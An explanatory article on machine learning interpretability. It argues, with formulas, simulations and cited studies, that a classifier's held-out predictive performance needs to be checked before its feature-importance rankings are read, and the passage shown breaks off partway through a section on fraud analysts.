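# Checking a Classifier's Performance Before Interpreting Its Feature Importance

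## What feature-importance scores measure, and the rule to check performance first

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or patients into likely or unlikely to return to hospital. It learns from past cases whose true outcomes, called labels, are already known. The facts it works from, such as age or blood pressure, are its features. Many classifiers are too complicated to understand by inspecting them directly, so researchers have devised feature-importance methods, which score each feature by how much it contributes to the model's output or accuracy. Analysts usually present these scores as a ranking. Statisticians and machine learning researchers have long advised checking how well a classifier predicts before interpreting that ranking.

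Suppose a clinic trains a classifier to predict which patients will be back in hospital within a month. The software prints a chart of ten risk factors, with age first, the number of medicines second, and clear gaps between the bars. Further down the page, it lists the classifier's AUC as 0.52.

AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive case, here a patient who returned to hospital, than to a random negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The clinic's classifier has an AUC of 0.52, so it scores the returning patient higher in 52 of every 100 such pairs. Accuracy is harder to interpret. If nine in ten patients don't return, a model that always predicts "no return" is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

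Either figure is meaningful only when measured on held-out data, which are cases that the clinic did not use to train the model, choose its features or tune its settings. A flexible model can memorise its training cases. In *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, a classifier predicts who survived the Titanic. It correctly classifies every training passenger and 81.4% of the held-out ones.

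A classifier is near-random if its held-out performance is indistinguishable from chance or only negligibly better. The clinic's model looks near-random, but a reader can't tell this from the chart of risk factors, because of how software computes the bars.

### Three ways to compute a score

*Towards Public Administration Research Based on Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) lists three common methods: SHAP, permutation importance and the importance scores built into tree models.

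Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which explains one prediction at a time. Say the clinic's model predicts a 15% risk for the average patient and 22% for one particular man. SHAP divides the gap of seven points among his features. It starts from the average prediction, reveals his features one by one, and records how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The order of revealing can change the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

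$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all $M$ features, $S$ is any group of features without feature $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $j$. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a team's winnings among its players.

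For a linear model with independent features, the sum reduces to $\phi_j = w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If the model adds 0.4 points of risk per year of age, the average patient is 60 and this man is 70, then age accounts for four of his seven points, whether the weight of 0.4 reflects a real effect of age or an accident of the training sample.

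To rank features across patients, analysts average each feature's absolute SHAP values over all $N$ cases, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\phi_{ij}|$, as in *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026). Absolute values keep positive and negative contributions from cancelling, so any feature that changes the predictions at all gets a positive score.

Permutation importance starts from the model's performance. The analyst measures a score $s$ on some dataset, shuffles one feature's values among the cases so that each patient gets somebody else's age, and measures the score again. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a chapter of the library's user guide, has the formula, with $K$ shuffles of feature $j$ and $s_{k,j}$ the score after the $k$-th:

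$$i_j = s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

The guide's example is a model of diabetes progression with a held-out $R^2$ of 0.356, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everybody. Shuffling one blood measurement lowers the $R^2$ by 0.204, and shuffling body mass index lowers it by 0.176, both large drops relative to the starting score. The clinic's model has an AUC only 0.02 above guessing, so its permutation scores will usually be tiny, but this is hard to see in a chart scaled so that the longest bar fills the page.

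The third method works only for models made of decision trees, which split the training cases again and again by questions such as "older than 65?". A good split produces groups that are purer than the group it started from. The usual measure of mixture is Gini impurity, which for two classes is $2p(1-p)$, with $p$ the share of positives. A group of 100 patients, half of whom returned, has impurity 0.5. If a split on age yields two groups of 50, one with 30 returners and the other with 20, each has impurity 0.48, and age earns a credit of 0.02. The importance of feature $j$ adds up these credits:

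$$\mathrm{MDI}_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{splits of tree }t\text{ on }j}\frac{n_v}{n}\,\Delta G(v)$$

MDI stands for "mean decrease in impurity", $T$ is the number of trees, $n_v/n$ is the share of training cases that reach split $v$, and $\Delta G(v)$ is the decrease in impurity at that split. Software then usually rescales the scores to sum to 1, so the clinic's ten bars would add up to 100% however little the trees had learned.

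Impurity importance can also overrate columns with many distinct values, because they offer many places to split. In the Titanic example, scikit-learn's developers added two columns of random values to the passenger data. One of them, which had a different number for every passenger, ranked among the most important features because the trees had used it to memorise the training cases. When the developers shuffled that column on held-out passengers, accuracy hardly changed.

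### What the model uses and what matters in the world

SHAP is an output-based score, meaning that it is calculated from the model's predictions alone. An analyst can therefore compute the whole ranking for a trained model without knowing which patients returned to hospital. Permutation importance is loss-based and requires the true outcomes, because it measures how much the prediction error grows after shuffling a feature's values. Impurity importance fits neither description well, since it uses true outcomes, but only those of the cases used to train the model.

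In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) recommend a loss-based score on held-out data for finding which features help the model predict new cases. For finding which features the model relies on, helpful or not, they recommend an output-based score such as SHAP. In their simulation with pure noise, SHAP showed that the model used some features, while permutation importance showed that none of them helped.

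The choice of method depends on whether a reader of the clinic's chart wants to know what this model relies on or what is related to hospital readmission in the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example of each. In the first, a bank turns down a loan applicant, who asks what to change. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model relies on, even if the model is not sensible, because that model makes the decision. In the second, a cancer biologist trains a model to find the genes behind a drug response. The biologist has little interest in the model itself and could use any other that predicted equally well.

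Chen and colleagues showed that the difference also affects how SHAP values are computed. To calculate $v(S)$, software has to fill in the features it treats as unknown. It can draw them without regard to the known features (the interventional version) or preserve the correlations found in the data (the observational version). On real loan records, the team set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one after another. The model's predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. For the biology case, they used expression data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of the genes plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

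Despite the gene result, choosing a better SHAP version cannot answer the question about the world on its own. Both versions redistribute credit for the model's predictions, and in this experiment the model had a real signal to learn. If the model had missed that signal, neither version could have corrected the mistake, because neither has access to the outcomes. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) makes a similar point: SHAP's mathematical guarantees hold for the game the analyst has set up, but do not extend to the malicious behaviour the analyst is trying to understand.

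Feature-importance scores for a near-random classifier can still explain the model's decisions, but they are weak evidence about what causes or predicts the outcome. Suppose the clinic has already used its model to decide who gets a follow-up call. A patient who didn't get one can ask why, and "the model gave you a low score, mostly because of your age" may be correct. An auditor checking whether the model relies on ethnicity also needs to know how the model behaves, since a model that predicts badly can still treat people unfairly. But the clinic can't tell its doctors that age is the leading cause, or even the leading predictor, of readmission, because an AUC of 0.52 gives very little reason to think the model has learned how readmission works.

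Switching to a loss-based score does not remove the difficulty. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which an outcome $Y$ and an unrelated feature $X_1$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. The model predicts $X_1 - X_2$, which is always zero, so its mean squared error is 1, the same as from always predicting the average. When $X_1$ is shuffled, the two copies no longer cancel and the error rises to 3. $X_1$ therefore gets a permutation importance of 2, although it is unrelated to the outcome and the model has no predictive power. A poorly fitting model can also fail to capture a real association, and the feature then scores zero.

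Ewald and colleagues also show that "related to the outcome" is too vague. A doctor with a panel of biomarkers may ask whether one of them is associated with the disease by itself, or whether it still adds information once all the others are known. A marker that duplicates another can be associated with the disease yet add no information. No single importance score can answer both questions, even for an excellent model.

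### Where the rule comes from

Leo Breiman made the central argument for checking performance first in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). He criticized his fellow statisticians' habit of assuming a simple equation, fitting it to data and reading the coefficients as facts about nature. He wrote that conclusions drawn this way are about the model's mechanism, and may be wrong if the model emulates nature poorly. He proposed checking how closely the model's output matches the actual outcome in cases that weren't used to fit it.

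Breiman's main example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Calling everyone a survivor gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard medical tool, reduced this to 17.4%, or about five fewer mistakes among the 155 patients. Its coefficients identified variables 7 and 11 as important. When Breiman refitted the regression on those two alone, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than calling everyone a survivor. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had an error of 12.3% and identified variables 12 and 17 as important. A forest using either of those variables alone had an error of 14.3%. Breiman also computed permutation importance for the logistic regression, and variables 12 and 17 were still not in its top three. He remarked that the regression's importances might have been "accepted at face value" if nobody had checked its accuracy.

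This is one small dataset, and Breiman, who had developed random forests, was arguing for them. He also had no independent knowledge of which variables truly mattered. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) tested the general claim on 25 datasets. Liu and Udell weakened their models by training them on smaller and smaller samples, refitted them 200 times and compared the rankings. As accuracy rose, the rankings agreed better with one another, and the same three features took the top places more often. This supports Breiman, but rankings can agree and still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Liu and Udell also lowered accuracy by taking data away, so the effect of a weak model cannot be separated from that of a small sample. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to weak models trained on a lot of data.

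In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) split the accuracy of an interpretation into two parts. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. If predictive accuracy is poor, they wrote, any information taken from the model "is unlikely to be accurate". They thought interpretations of a model with modest accuracy might still be useful, but that outside checks, such as a further experiment, were then especially important. They also allowed that a fairness audit may put descriptive accuracy first, which fits the case of the patient who got no call.

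Sokol and Flach (2020) include the same concern in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for anyone who publishes or uses an explanation method. Under safety, they warn that a model that predicts badly tends to yield uninformative explanations, both of single cases and of the model as a whole. Their warning about single cases goes further than Breiman's, because a model that is good on average can still predict badly for a particular patient. They want explanations to come with a list of the sources of uncertainty, and they leave readers to discount the explanations rather than ruling them out.

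Most practitioners learn the rule from software documentation. In version 0.22, scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance* already advised users to evaluate a model on held-out data before computing importances. The advice appears in a warning box in version 1.7 and was still in the development version in August 2026. Breiman feared that people would believe in the features a weak model ranks highly, but the developers' reason is that the features it ranks low "could be very important for a good model".

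The documentation gives two different standards for how well a model should perform before its feature importance is interpreted. In the Titanic example, the developers ask for performance that is "high enough" but give no number. In the user guide, they go on to interpret the diabetes model because its score is well above chance. These standards can conflict, and choosing a threshold takes more guidance than the documentation gives. With several thousand patients in each group, an AUC of 0.52 can be clearly above chance but still far too low to help a doctor predict readmission.

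## How a classifier that has learned nothing still produces a ranking

For every case, the SHAP scores of all the features add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. The man's predicted risk is 22%, against an average of 15%, and the SHAP values for his features add up to the seven-point difference. "Accuracy" here means that the explanation matches the model, so the values add up to seven points whether or not he later came back to hospital.

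If every feature scored zero for every patient, each sum would be zero and each prediction would equal the average. So only a model that predicts the same thing for everybody gets a chart of zeros. The same reasoning puts a floor under the length of the bars, because absolute values can't cancel:

$$\sum_{j}\frac{1}{N}\sum_i|\phi_{ij}|\;\ge\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl|f(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr|$$

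The left side is the combined length of all the bars in the chart, and the right side is how far the predictions lie from their average. If the clinic's predictions typically lie five points from their average, the bars must total at least five points, even if the predictions are worthless.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley's formula is the only way to divide a prediction among features that satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are known, its score doesn't fall. None of the three conditions involves the true outcome. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof also takes $v(S)$ as given, so the analyst still has to choose how to fill in the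 unknown features. That choice affects which features get credit. According to *SHAP*, a chapter in the third edition of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, the interventional version always gives zero credit to a feature the model ignores, while the observational version can give it credit if it is correlated with a feature the model uses.

A model with nothing to learn still makes varied predictions because training picks the settings that best fit the training cases, and in a finite sample some feature always lines up with the outcome a little by chance. Even an untrained neural network with random starting weights gives different outputs for different inputs, so its features also get non-zero importance scores.

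Impurity importance has a similar problem. A split never raises average impurity, and lowers it unless the two groups have exactly the same share of positives. A tree-building algorithm tries many features and cut-offs and keeps the best split, so even in columns of random numbers it nearly always finds one that lowers impurity and adds to a feature's importance. This happens most easily in columns with many distinct values.

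### Ten features of pure noise

The algebra is simplest for a regression, where the outcome is a number. Suppose there are 100 cases with 10 features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is drawn from the same distribution, independently of the features, so all ten true coefficients are zero. An analyst who doesn't know this fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the 100 cases.

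The fitted coefficients scatter around zero. With $n$ cases and $p$ features, their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-p-2}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{88}}\approx 0.11$$

The largest of ten such coefficients is typically near 0.20 in absolute value, and the smallest is near 0.01. In this model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. A standard normal variable is on average 0.80 away from its mean, so the SHAP importance of feature $j$ is about $0.80\,|b_j|$, where $b_j$ is the fitted coefficient. The top feature gets roughly a quarter of the total importance, compared with a tenth if all features had equal shares, and the top three together get more than half.

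On new cases, this model's mean squared error is about 1.12, which is worse than the 1.00 from always predicting zero. Some of the usual summary figures still look respectable. The standard deviation of its predictions is about 0.34, a third of the outcome's. Its $R^2$ on the training cases averages 0.10, which would pass for a modest finding in some fields. In about 40% of such datasets, at least one of the ten features is significant at the 5% level.

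The amount of data affects the length of the bars but hardly changes their proportions. With 10,000 cases, the coefficients have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so every bar is about a tenth as long as with 100 cases, and the top feature still gets roughly a quarter of the total. With 20 cases, the bars are more than three times as long as with 100, and the error on new cases rises to about 2.4. A longer SHAP bar can therefore mean a worse model. If the analyst collects a second sample, there is a one in ten chance that the same feature ranks first again.

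A classifier behaves in much the same way. Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the log-odds of a positive case, so its SHAP values on the log-odds scale have the same form. Its weights also scatter around zero when the features are unrelated to the outcome.

### Permutation importance on training cases and on new ones

Permutation importance uses the true outcomes, so it could in principle show that the ten noise features are uninformative. Whether it does depends on which cases the analyst shuffles.

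Let the outcome be $Y=\sum_k\beta_kX_k+\varepsilon$, where the $\beta_k$ are the true coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise, and let the fitted model be $f(X)=\sum_k b_kX_k$. The features are again independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Write $r=Y-f(X)$ for the model's error on a case. Shuffling feature $j$ replaces $X_j$ with another case's value, $X_j'$, and changes the error from $r$ to $r+b_j(X_j-X_j')$. The mean squared error then changes by

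$$2b_j\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,(X_j-X_j')\bigr]+b_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j-X_j')^2\bigr]$$

On new cases, $\mathbb{E}[r\,X_j]=\beta_j-b_j$, which is how far the fitted coefficient misses the true one. $\mathbb{E}[r\,X_j']$ is zero because one case's value is unrelated to another case's error. The squared difference between two independent draws averages 2. The permutation importance is therefore

$$2b_j(\beta_j-b_j)+2b_j^2=2\beta_jb_j$$

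or twice the true coefficient times the fitted one. In the noise example every $\beta_j$ is zero, so every feature has an importance of zero on average, however large its fitted coefficient.

Least squares chooses the coefficients so that the errors on the training cases are uncorrelated with every feature. The first term is therefore zero on those cases, and the importance is about $2b_j^2$, which is positive for every feature with a non-zero coefficient.

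*Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) shows that when the true relationship is a sum of separate contributions from each feature and the model is exactly right, a feature's permutation importance is twice the variance of its contribution, which here is $2\beta_j^2$. The training-set formula is the same with $b_j$ in place of $\beta_j$, so it gives the score a feature would have if its accidental coefficient were the true one.

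The table shows a typical result for the ten noise features, sorted by the size of the fitted coefficient.

| Place | Coefficient, ignoring sign | SHAP importance | Share of SHAP total | Permutation importance, training cases | Permutation importance, new cases (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 24% | 0.080 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 18% | 0.045 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 14% | 0.029 | 0 |
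| 4 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 12% | 0.020 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 10% | 0.013 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.007 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 6% | 0.005 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 5% | 0.003 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.000 | 0 |

Permutation importance on the training cases ranks the features in the same order as SHAP. Squaring the coefficients makes the gaps between features look bigger, with the top feature getting nearly two fifths of the total.

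The zeros in the last column don't depend on the model being linear. If a feature is unrelated to the outcome and to all the other features, swapping its values among new cases produces data with the same statistical properties. So the expected score can't change, whether the model is linear or a forest and whether the score is squared error or AUC.

Correlation between features breaks this guarantee. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, derived a formula for linear models that allows for it. They state it as a ratio of errors; written as a difference, it is

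$$2b_j\Bigl(\mathrm{Cov}(Y,X_j)-\sum_{k\ne j}b_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_k,X_j)\Bigr)$$

In the counterexample by Ewald and colleagues, the model takes a useless feature and subtracts an exact copy of it. The formula gives an importance of $2\times 1\times(0+1)=2$, which matches the spurious importance they found.

The zeros are also only averages. On one set of 100 new cases, the top noise feature's score has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and about half of the ten features score above zero. An analyst who plots only the positive scores will rank about five features. scikit-learn's guide uses a stricter filter in its diabetes example, printing a feature only if its average drop in score is more than two standard deviations (measured across shuffles) above zero. In the noise example, each feature would pass that filter about one time in forty, so there is roughly a one in five chance that at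 least one of the ten passes.

### Flexible models trained on noise

Linear regression with ten features is a mild case, because it has few ways to fit noise. For their pure-noise simulation, Molnar and colleagues used xgboost, a library that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it with default settings on 20 features and a target, all drawn independently from uniform distributions. The best possible model would have predicted the same number every time, but with little training data, xgboost fitted the noise and its predictions varied. The SHAP chart showed sizeable importance for several features, while permutation importance on test data was close to zero for all 20.

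*Feature Importance*, a chapter in the first edition of Molnar's textbook, gives an earlier example. Molnar used 200 cases with 50 random features and a random target to train a support vector machine, a flexible model that bases its predictions on how similar a case is to the training cases. He compared the task to predicting tomorrow's temperature from the latest lottery numbers. The average error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on 200 new cases. Always predicting the mean, which requires no features, would have given 0.78, slightly better than the model's error on new cases.

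Molnar then computed permutation importance as the error after shuffling a feature divided by the error before, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. On the training data, the top feature, X42, scored 1.21, so shuffling it raised the error by 21%. On the new data it scored 1.04, which a reader who saw only that number might take for a small real effect.

In the first edition, Molnar wrote that he had no definite answer on whether analysts should use training or test data. The argument for test data was that training error is too optimistic, and so is any importance computed from it. But the model did depend on X42, as a plot of its average prediction against that feature confirmed, and the test-set score barely showed this. Molnar also had a practical objection to using test data, which was that people usually want to train their final model on all their data, leaving none for testing. Cross-validation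 trains several models and tests each on the cases it didn't see, so it gives importances for those models and not for the final one.

By the third edition, Molnar had settled on computing permutation importance on unseen data, which seems right. The training-set score reflects how much the model relies on a feature, but it is measured as lost accuracy, so readers will easily mistake it for evidence that the feature predicts something. The practical objection to holding out data has some force with small datasets, but it is a reason to use cross-validation and to admit that the final model may differ a little from the models tested. It doesn't make the training-set score more informative about new patients.

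The choice between training and held-out data matters less for SHAP. *Model Interpretation*, a chapter of mlr3book, a guide to machine learning in R, notes this about prediction-based methods in general. It holds in the linear example because a feature's SHAP importance depends on its fitted coefficient and on how much its values vary, and both are the same for new patients from the same population. So a SHAP chart computed on held-out data still doesn't show whether the model works.

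It is useful to compare permutation importance on training and held-out data. scikit-learn's developers suggest that features that matter on the training set but not on held-out data may be causing the model to overfit. In Molnar's example, the drop from 1.21 to 1.04 is a warning sign of this kind, but the two error figures, 0.29 and 0.82, are a clearer one.

Most real datasets mix useful features with useless ones. *A Tutorial on Best Practices and Pitfalls in Applying Machine Learning* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a code example for environmental researchers that adds noise variables to a small dataset. The model did well on its training data but worse on unseen data, and it gave non-negligible importance to variables unrelated to the process that generated the data. Yan and colleagues say that SHAP faithfully reflects how the model uses its features, including spurious patterns.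 They recommend evaluating a model before interpreting it, then checking whether the importance pattern is similar on training and test data.

More data doesn't always remove spurious importance scores. *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) simulated outcomes from a known decision tree in which one feature had a true importance of 0.8, two others had 0.1 each, and the rest had none. xgboost's built-in importance for the useless features fell only slightly as the sample grew and was still clearly above zero with 5,000 cases. SHAP gave them even higher scores. Both methods ranked the strongest feature first, but when the data were noisier, they gave similar scores to the two weak features and three useless ones, so the ranking below first place was unreliable.

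A useful feature and a harmful one can also have equally long SHAP bars. Samuele Mazzanti, a data scientist, separates the two in KDnuggets' *Your Features Are Important?*. For each case, he subtracts a feature's SHAP value from the prediction and checks whether the error goes up or down. A positive "error contribution" means the predictions would have been better on average without that feature's SHAP values.

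Mazzanti compared how much each feature moved a model's predictions with how much it reduced the error. The model predicted the return on gold 22 days ahead from 120 features, mostly the recent returns of other assets. On the training data, the features that moved the predictions most also reduced the error most, but on validation data some of them increased it. The previous day's return on a US bond fund moved the predictions by 0.092 percentage points on average and made them 0.013 points worse. Removing the most harmful features first led to a final model with an average test error of 1.94, compared with 2.04 when the least important were removed first. Both errors are probably too low, because Mazzanti divided the days at random, so training and test days were often adjacent and their 22-day returns overlapped. Even so, the bond fund shows that a feature can have a visible bar in an importance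 chart while making the predictions worse.

### Normalised shares, sorted bars and top-ten lists

Importance scores contain little information about whether the model works, and the usual ways of presenting them remove it. Rescaling the scores into shares of a total removes the most. Tree software usually does this to impurity scores, and many analysts also turn SHAP and permutation scores into percentages. In the linear example, the bars for 10,000 cases were a tenth as long as those for 100, a hint that there was little to find, but the two charts look alike once the analyst converts the scores into shares.

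Rescaling is even worse for held-out permutation importance, because the total may be close to zero. Suppose that shuffling age lowers the clinic's AUC by 0.004, shuffling the number of medicines lowers it by 0.002, shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 0.001, and shuffling any other feature has no effect. These drops are negligible, but rescaling turns them into shares of 57%, 29% and 14%, so age appears to account for more than half of readmission risk.

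Keeping the original units helps, but less for SHAP than for permutation importance. In the penguin example in Molnar's *SHAP* chapter, a random forest predicts each bird's sex, and body mass moves the predicted probability by an average of 25 percentage points. A reader can see that this is large, but it measures only how much the predictions move, and an overfitted model can move its predictions a long way in the wrong direction.

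Sorting makes random scores look orderly. Ten random numbers look jumbled in their original order but form a smooth slope when arranged from largest to smallest, as in the table above. Software usually draws the bars in this order, so the reader sees a leading factor, a few secondary ones and a tail, and mistakes the slope for structure in the data. Taking absolute values strengthens this impression, since noise coefficients of −0.20 and 0.20 both become long positive bars.

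A top-ten list adds a selection effect. If a model has 50 noise features and thousands of training cases, the ten with the largest coefficients will hold about 44% of the total SHAP importance, and their bars will be, on average, more than twice as long as the average bar for all 50. A reader who sees all 50 might notice how gradually the scores decline, but a top-ten list shows only the features whose coefficients were largest by chance.

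Adding features that are known to be useless can restore a basis for comparison. Tree models sometimes split on noise, which gives noise features non-zero Shapley values, so a cut-off at zero can't separate useful features from useless ones. *LLpowershap* (2024), a feature selection method, therefore adds five columns of random numbers from different distributions and compares each real feature with the highest-scoring random column.

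A single comparison of this kind is weak evidence. If an analyst adds five random columns to the ten noise features in the linear example, all 15 are equally useless and equally likely to rank first. The chance that one of the original ten ranks first, ahead of all five random columns, is therefore two in three. *LLpowershap* repeats the comparison over many iterations partly for this reason, but the analyst in the linear example could have found out with less computation that there was nothing to rank, by comparing the model's error on new cases with the error from always predicting the average.

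## Why an explanation cannot stand in for predictive validity

A classifier has predictive validity if someone has shown that it predicts the true outcome on held-out data from the population of interest. The clinic may be tempted to skip this test if its SHAP chart looks medically sensible. But SHAP makes no use of the outcomes, so the chart would look the same whether the model's predictions were right or wrong. The argument has three premises:

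1. An output-based method computes its scores from the model and the inputs alone.
2. A model's accuracy also depends on the true labels.
3. The same model and inputs can occur with different labels, some of which make the model accurate and others useless.

Nobody can work out a model's accuracy from an output-based explanation alone. If $f$ is the model, $X$ the inputs and $Y$ the labels, the explanation is $E=g(f,X)$ and the performance is $P=h(f,X,Y)$. Changing $Y$ while keeping $f$ and $X$ fixed can change $P$ but leaves $E$ the same, so no rule can turn $E$ into $P$.

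Suppose the clinic scores 1,000 patients on the day they leave hospital, and 100 of them come back within a month. If those 100 had the highest scores, the AUC is 1. If they are a random draw from the 1,000, the AUC is about 0.5. If they had the lowest scores, the AUC is 0. The SHAP values are the same in all three cases because the model and the patients' features are the same.

The one exception is a model that predicts the same thing for everybody, because its AUC is 0.5 whatever the labels.

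SHAP meets the first premise, and so does LIME, another popular method, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. To explain how a classifier sorted a document, LIME makes thousands of copies with some of the words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

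Here $z$ is a copy, $z'$ records which words it still contains, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original document $x$. The explanation is the few words that $g$ uses, with their weights. LIME fits $g$ to the classifier's output $f(z)$, whereas an ordinary regression would use the true outcome.

The clinic trained its model on real outcomes, so the model must reflect them to some degree, but what it learned may be an accident of the training cases, as it was with the ten noise features. The labels can also change in practice while the model stays fixed. If the hospital starts sending nurses to visit its oldest patients after discharge, age may stop predicting readmission. Because the model and the incoming patients would be the same as before, the SHAP chart would be too, but the AUC would fall.

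### Importance scores that use the labels

The argument does not apply to held-out permutation importance, which uses the true labels. Its calculation starts from the unshuffled score $s$, which already tests predictive validity. An analyst who has computed the importances therefore also has the AUC and can report it.

The bars still cannot replace $s$. Suppose the outcome is $Y=X_1+X_2$, where the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, but the model gets the sign of the second effect wrong and predicts $X_1-X_2$. The formula $2\beta_jb_j$ gives $X_1$ an importance of 2 and $X_2$ an importance of −2. $X_1$ does help the model, and a chart of the positive scores would give it a long bar. But the model's mean squared error is 4, twice the error from always predicting the average.

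Impurity scores don't change after training ends, so they are the same in all three of the clinic's possible worlds.

### Whether experts can recognise a bad model from its explanations

The argument concerns what an explanation shows by itself, but people reading an explanation also bring their own knowledge. If a patient's ID number is at the top of a feature importance chart, a doctor can tell that something is wrong without seeing any outcomes. This is the best objection to the argument, and Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in several experiments.

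"'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" first tested LIME with simulated users and classifiers that sorted product reviews into positive and negative. Ten artificial features were added to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other, so a classifier could use it to improve its accuracy. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of both classes and was useless. The simulated user had to choose between two random forests whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies were at least 5% apart, so validation accuracy couldn't identify the better one. The user examined explanations for a few validation reviews, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800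 runs, LIME's explanations led to the better forest more often than those from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time.

Next, the team recruited people online who knew something about religion but weren't machine learning experts, and asked them to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts, but it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting". The second was 88.6% accurate, and the team had removed many such words from its training data. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the first was only 57.3% accurate and the second was 69.0% accurate. Participants who compared the explanations side by side were good at picking the second, even though the first was more accurate on the held-out posts.

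In a third experiment, the team deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, and three trusted it afterward.

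These experiments show that explanations can reveal faults in a model with a good validation score, but they give much less support for using explanations in place of validation. Every model had learned something. The husky classifier had learned to detect snow, and even the worse newsgroup classifier scored above the 50% expected from guessing on the web pages. The faults were also easy to recognise. The team had programmed the simulated users to know which features were artificial, and no expertise is needed to see that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion. Ribeiro and colleagues also needed labelled test data to establish which classifier was better, and they present explanations as a complement to held-out accuracy.

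The feature importance ranking of a near-random clinic model may not reveal how poorly the model predicts readmission. The clinic's staff recorded age, number of medicines and blood pressure because each could affect readmission, so a doctor can probably think of a medical reason for whichever one ranks first.

Experts can also reject a good model because its explanation looks wrong. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which age raises the risk of kidney disease. They trained xgboost on 20,000 hospital patients from this population and tested it on 100,000 more. The model had an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the observed rates. Yet the SHAP plot showed that it gave older patients a lower risk. Both age and kidney disease can lead to a hospital stay, so younger hospital patients were more likely to have kidney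 disease than older ones, who had often come for other reasons. The model was right about hospital patients, but a doctor who knew only that kidney disease becomes more common with age might have rejected it.

Practitioners often judge explanations by their fit with expert knowledge. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Fifteen had compared the explanations with expert knowledge. Eight had either not checked that the explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were. The sample is small, and an explanation's faithfulness is different from the model's accuracy.

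### What readers do with uninformative explanations

A chart from a useless model can do harm if readers don't disregard uninformative explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) tested how three professional fraud analysts responded to such explanations in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*. The analysts reviewed an online retailer's past orders that a random forest had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. About 15% of these orders were fraudulent. The analysts could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

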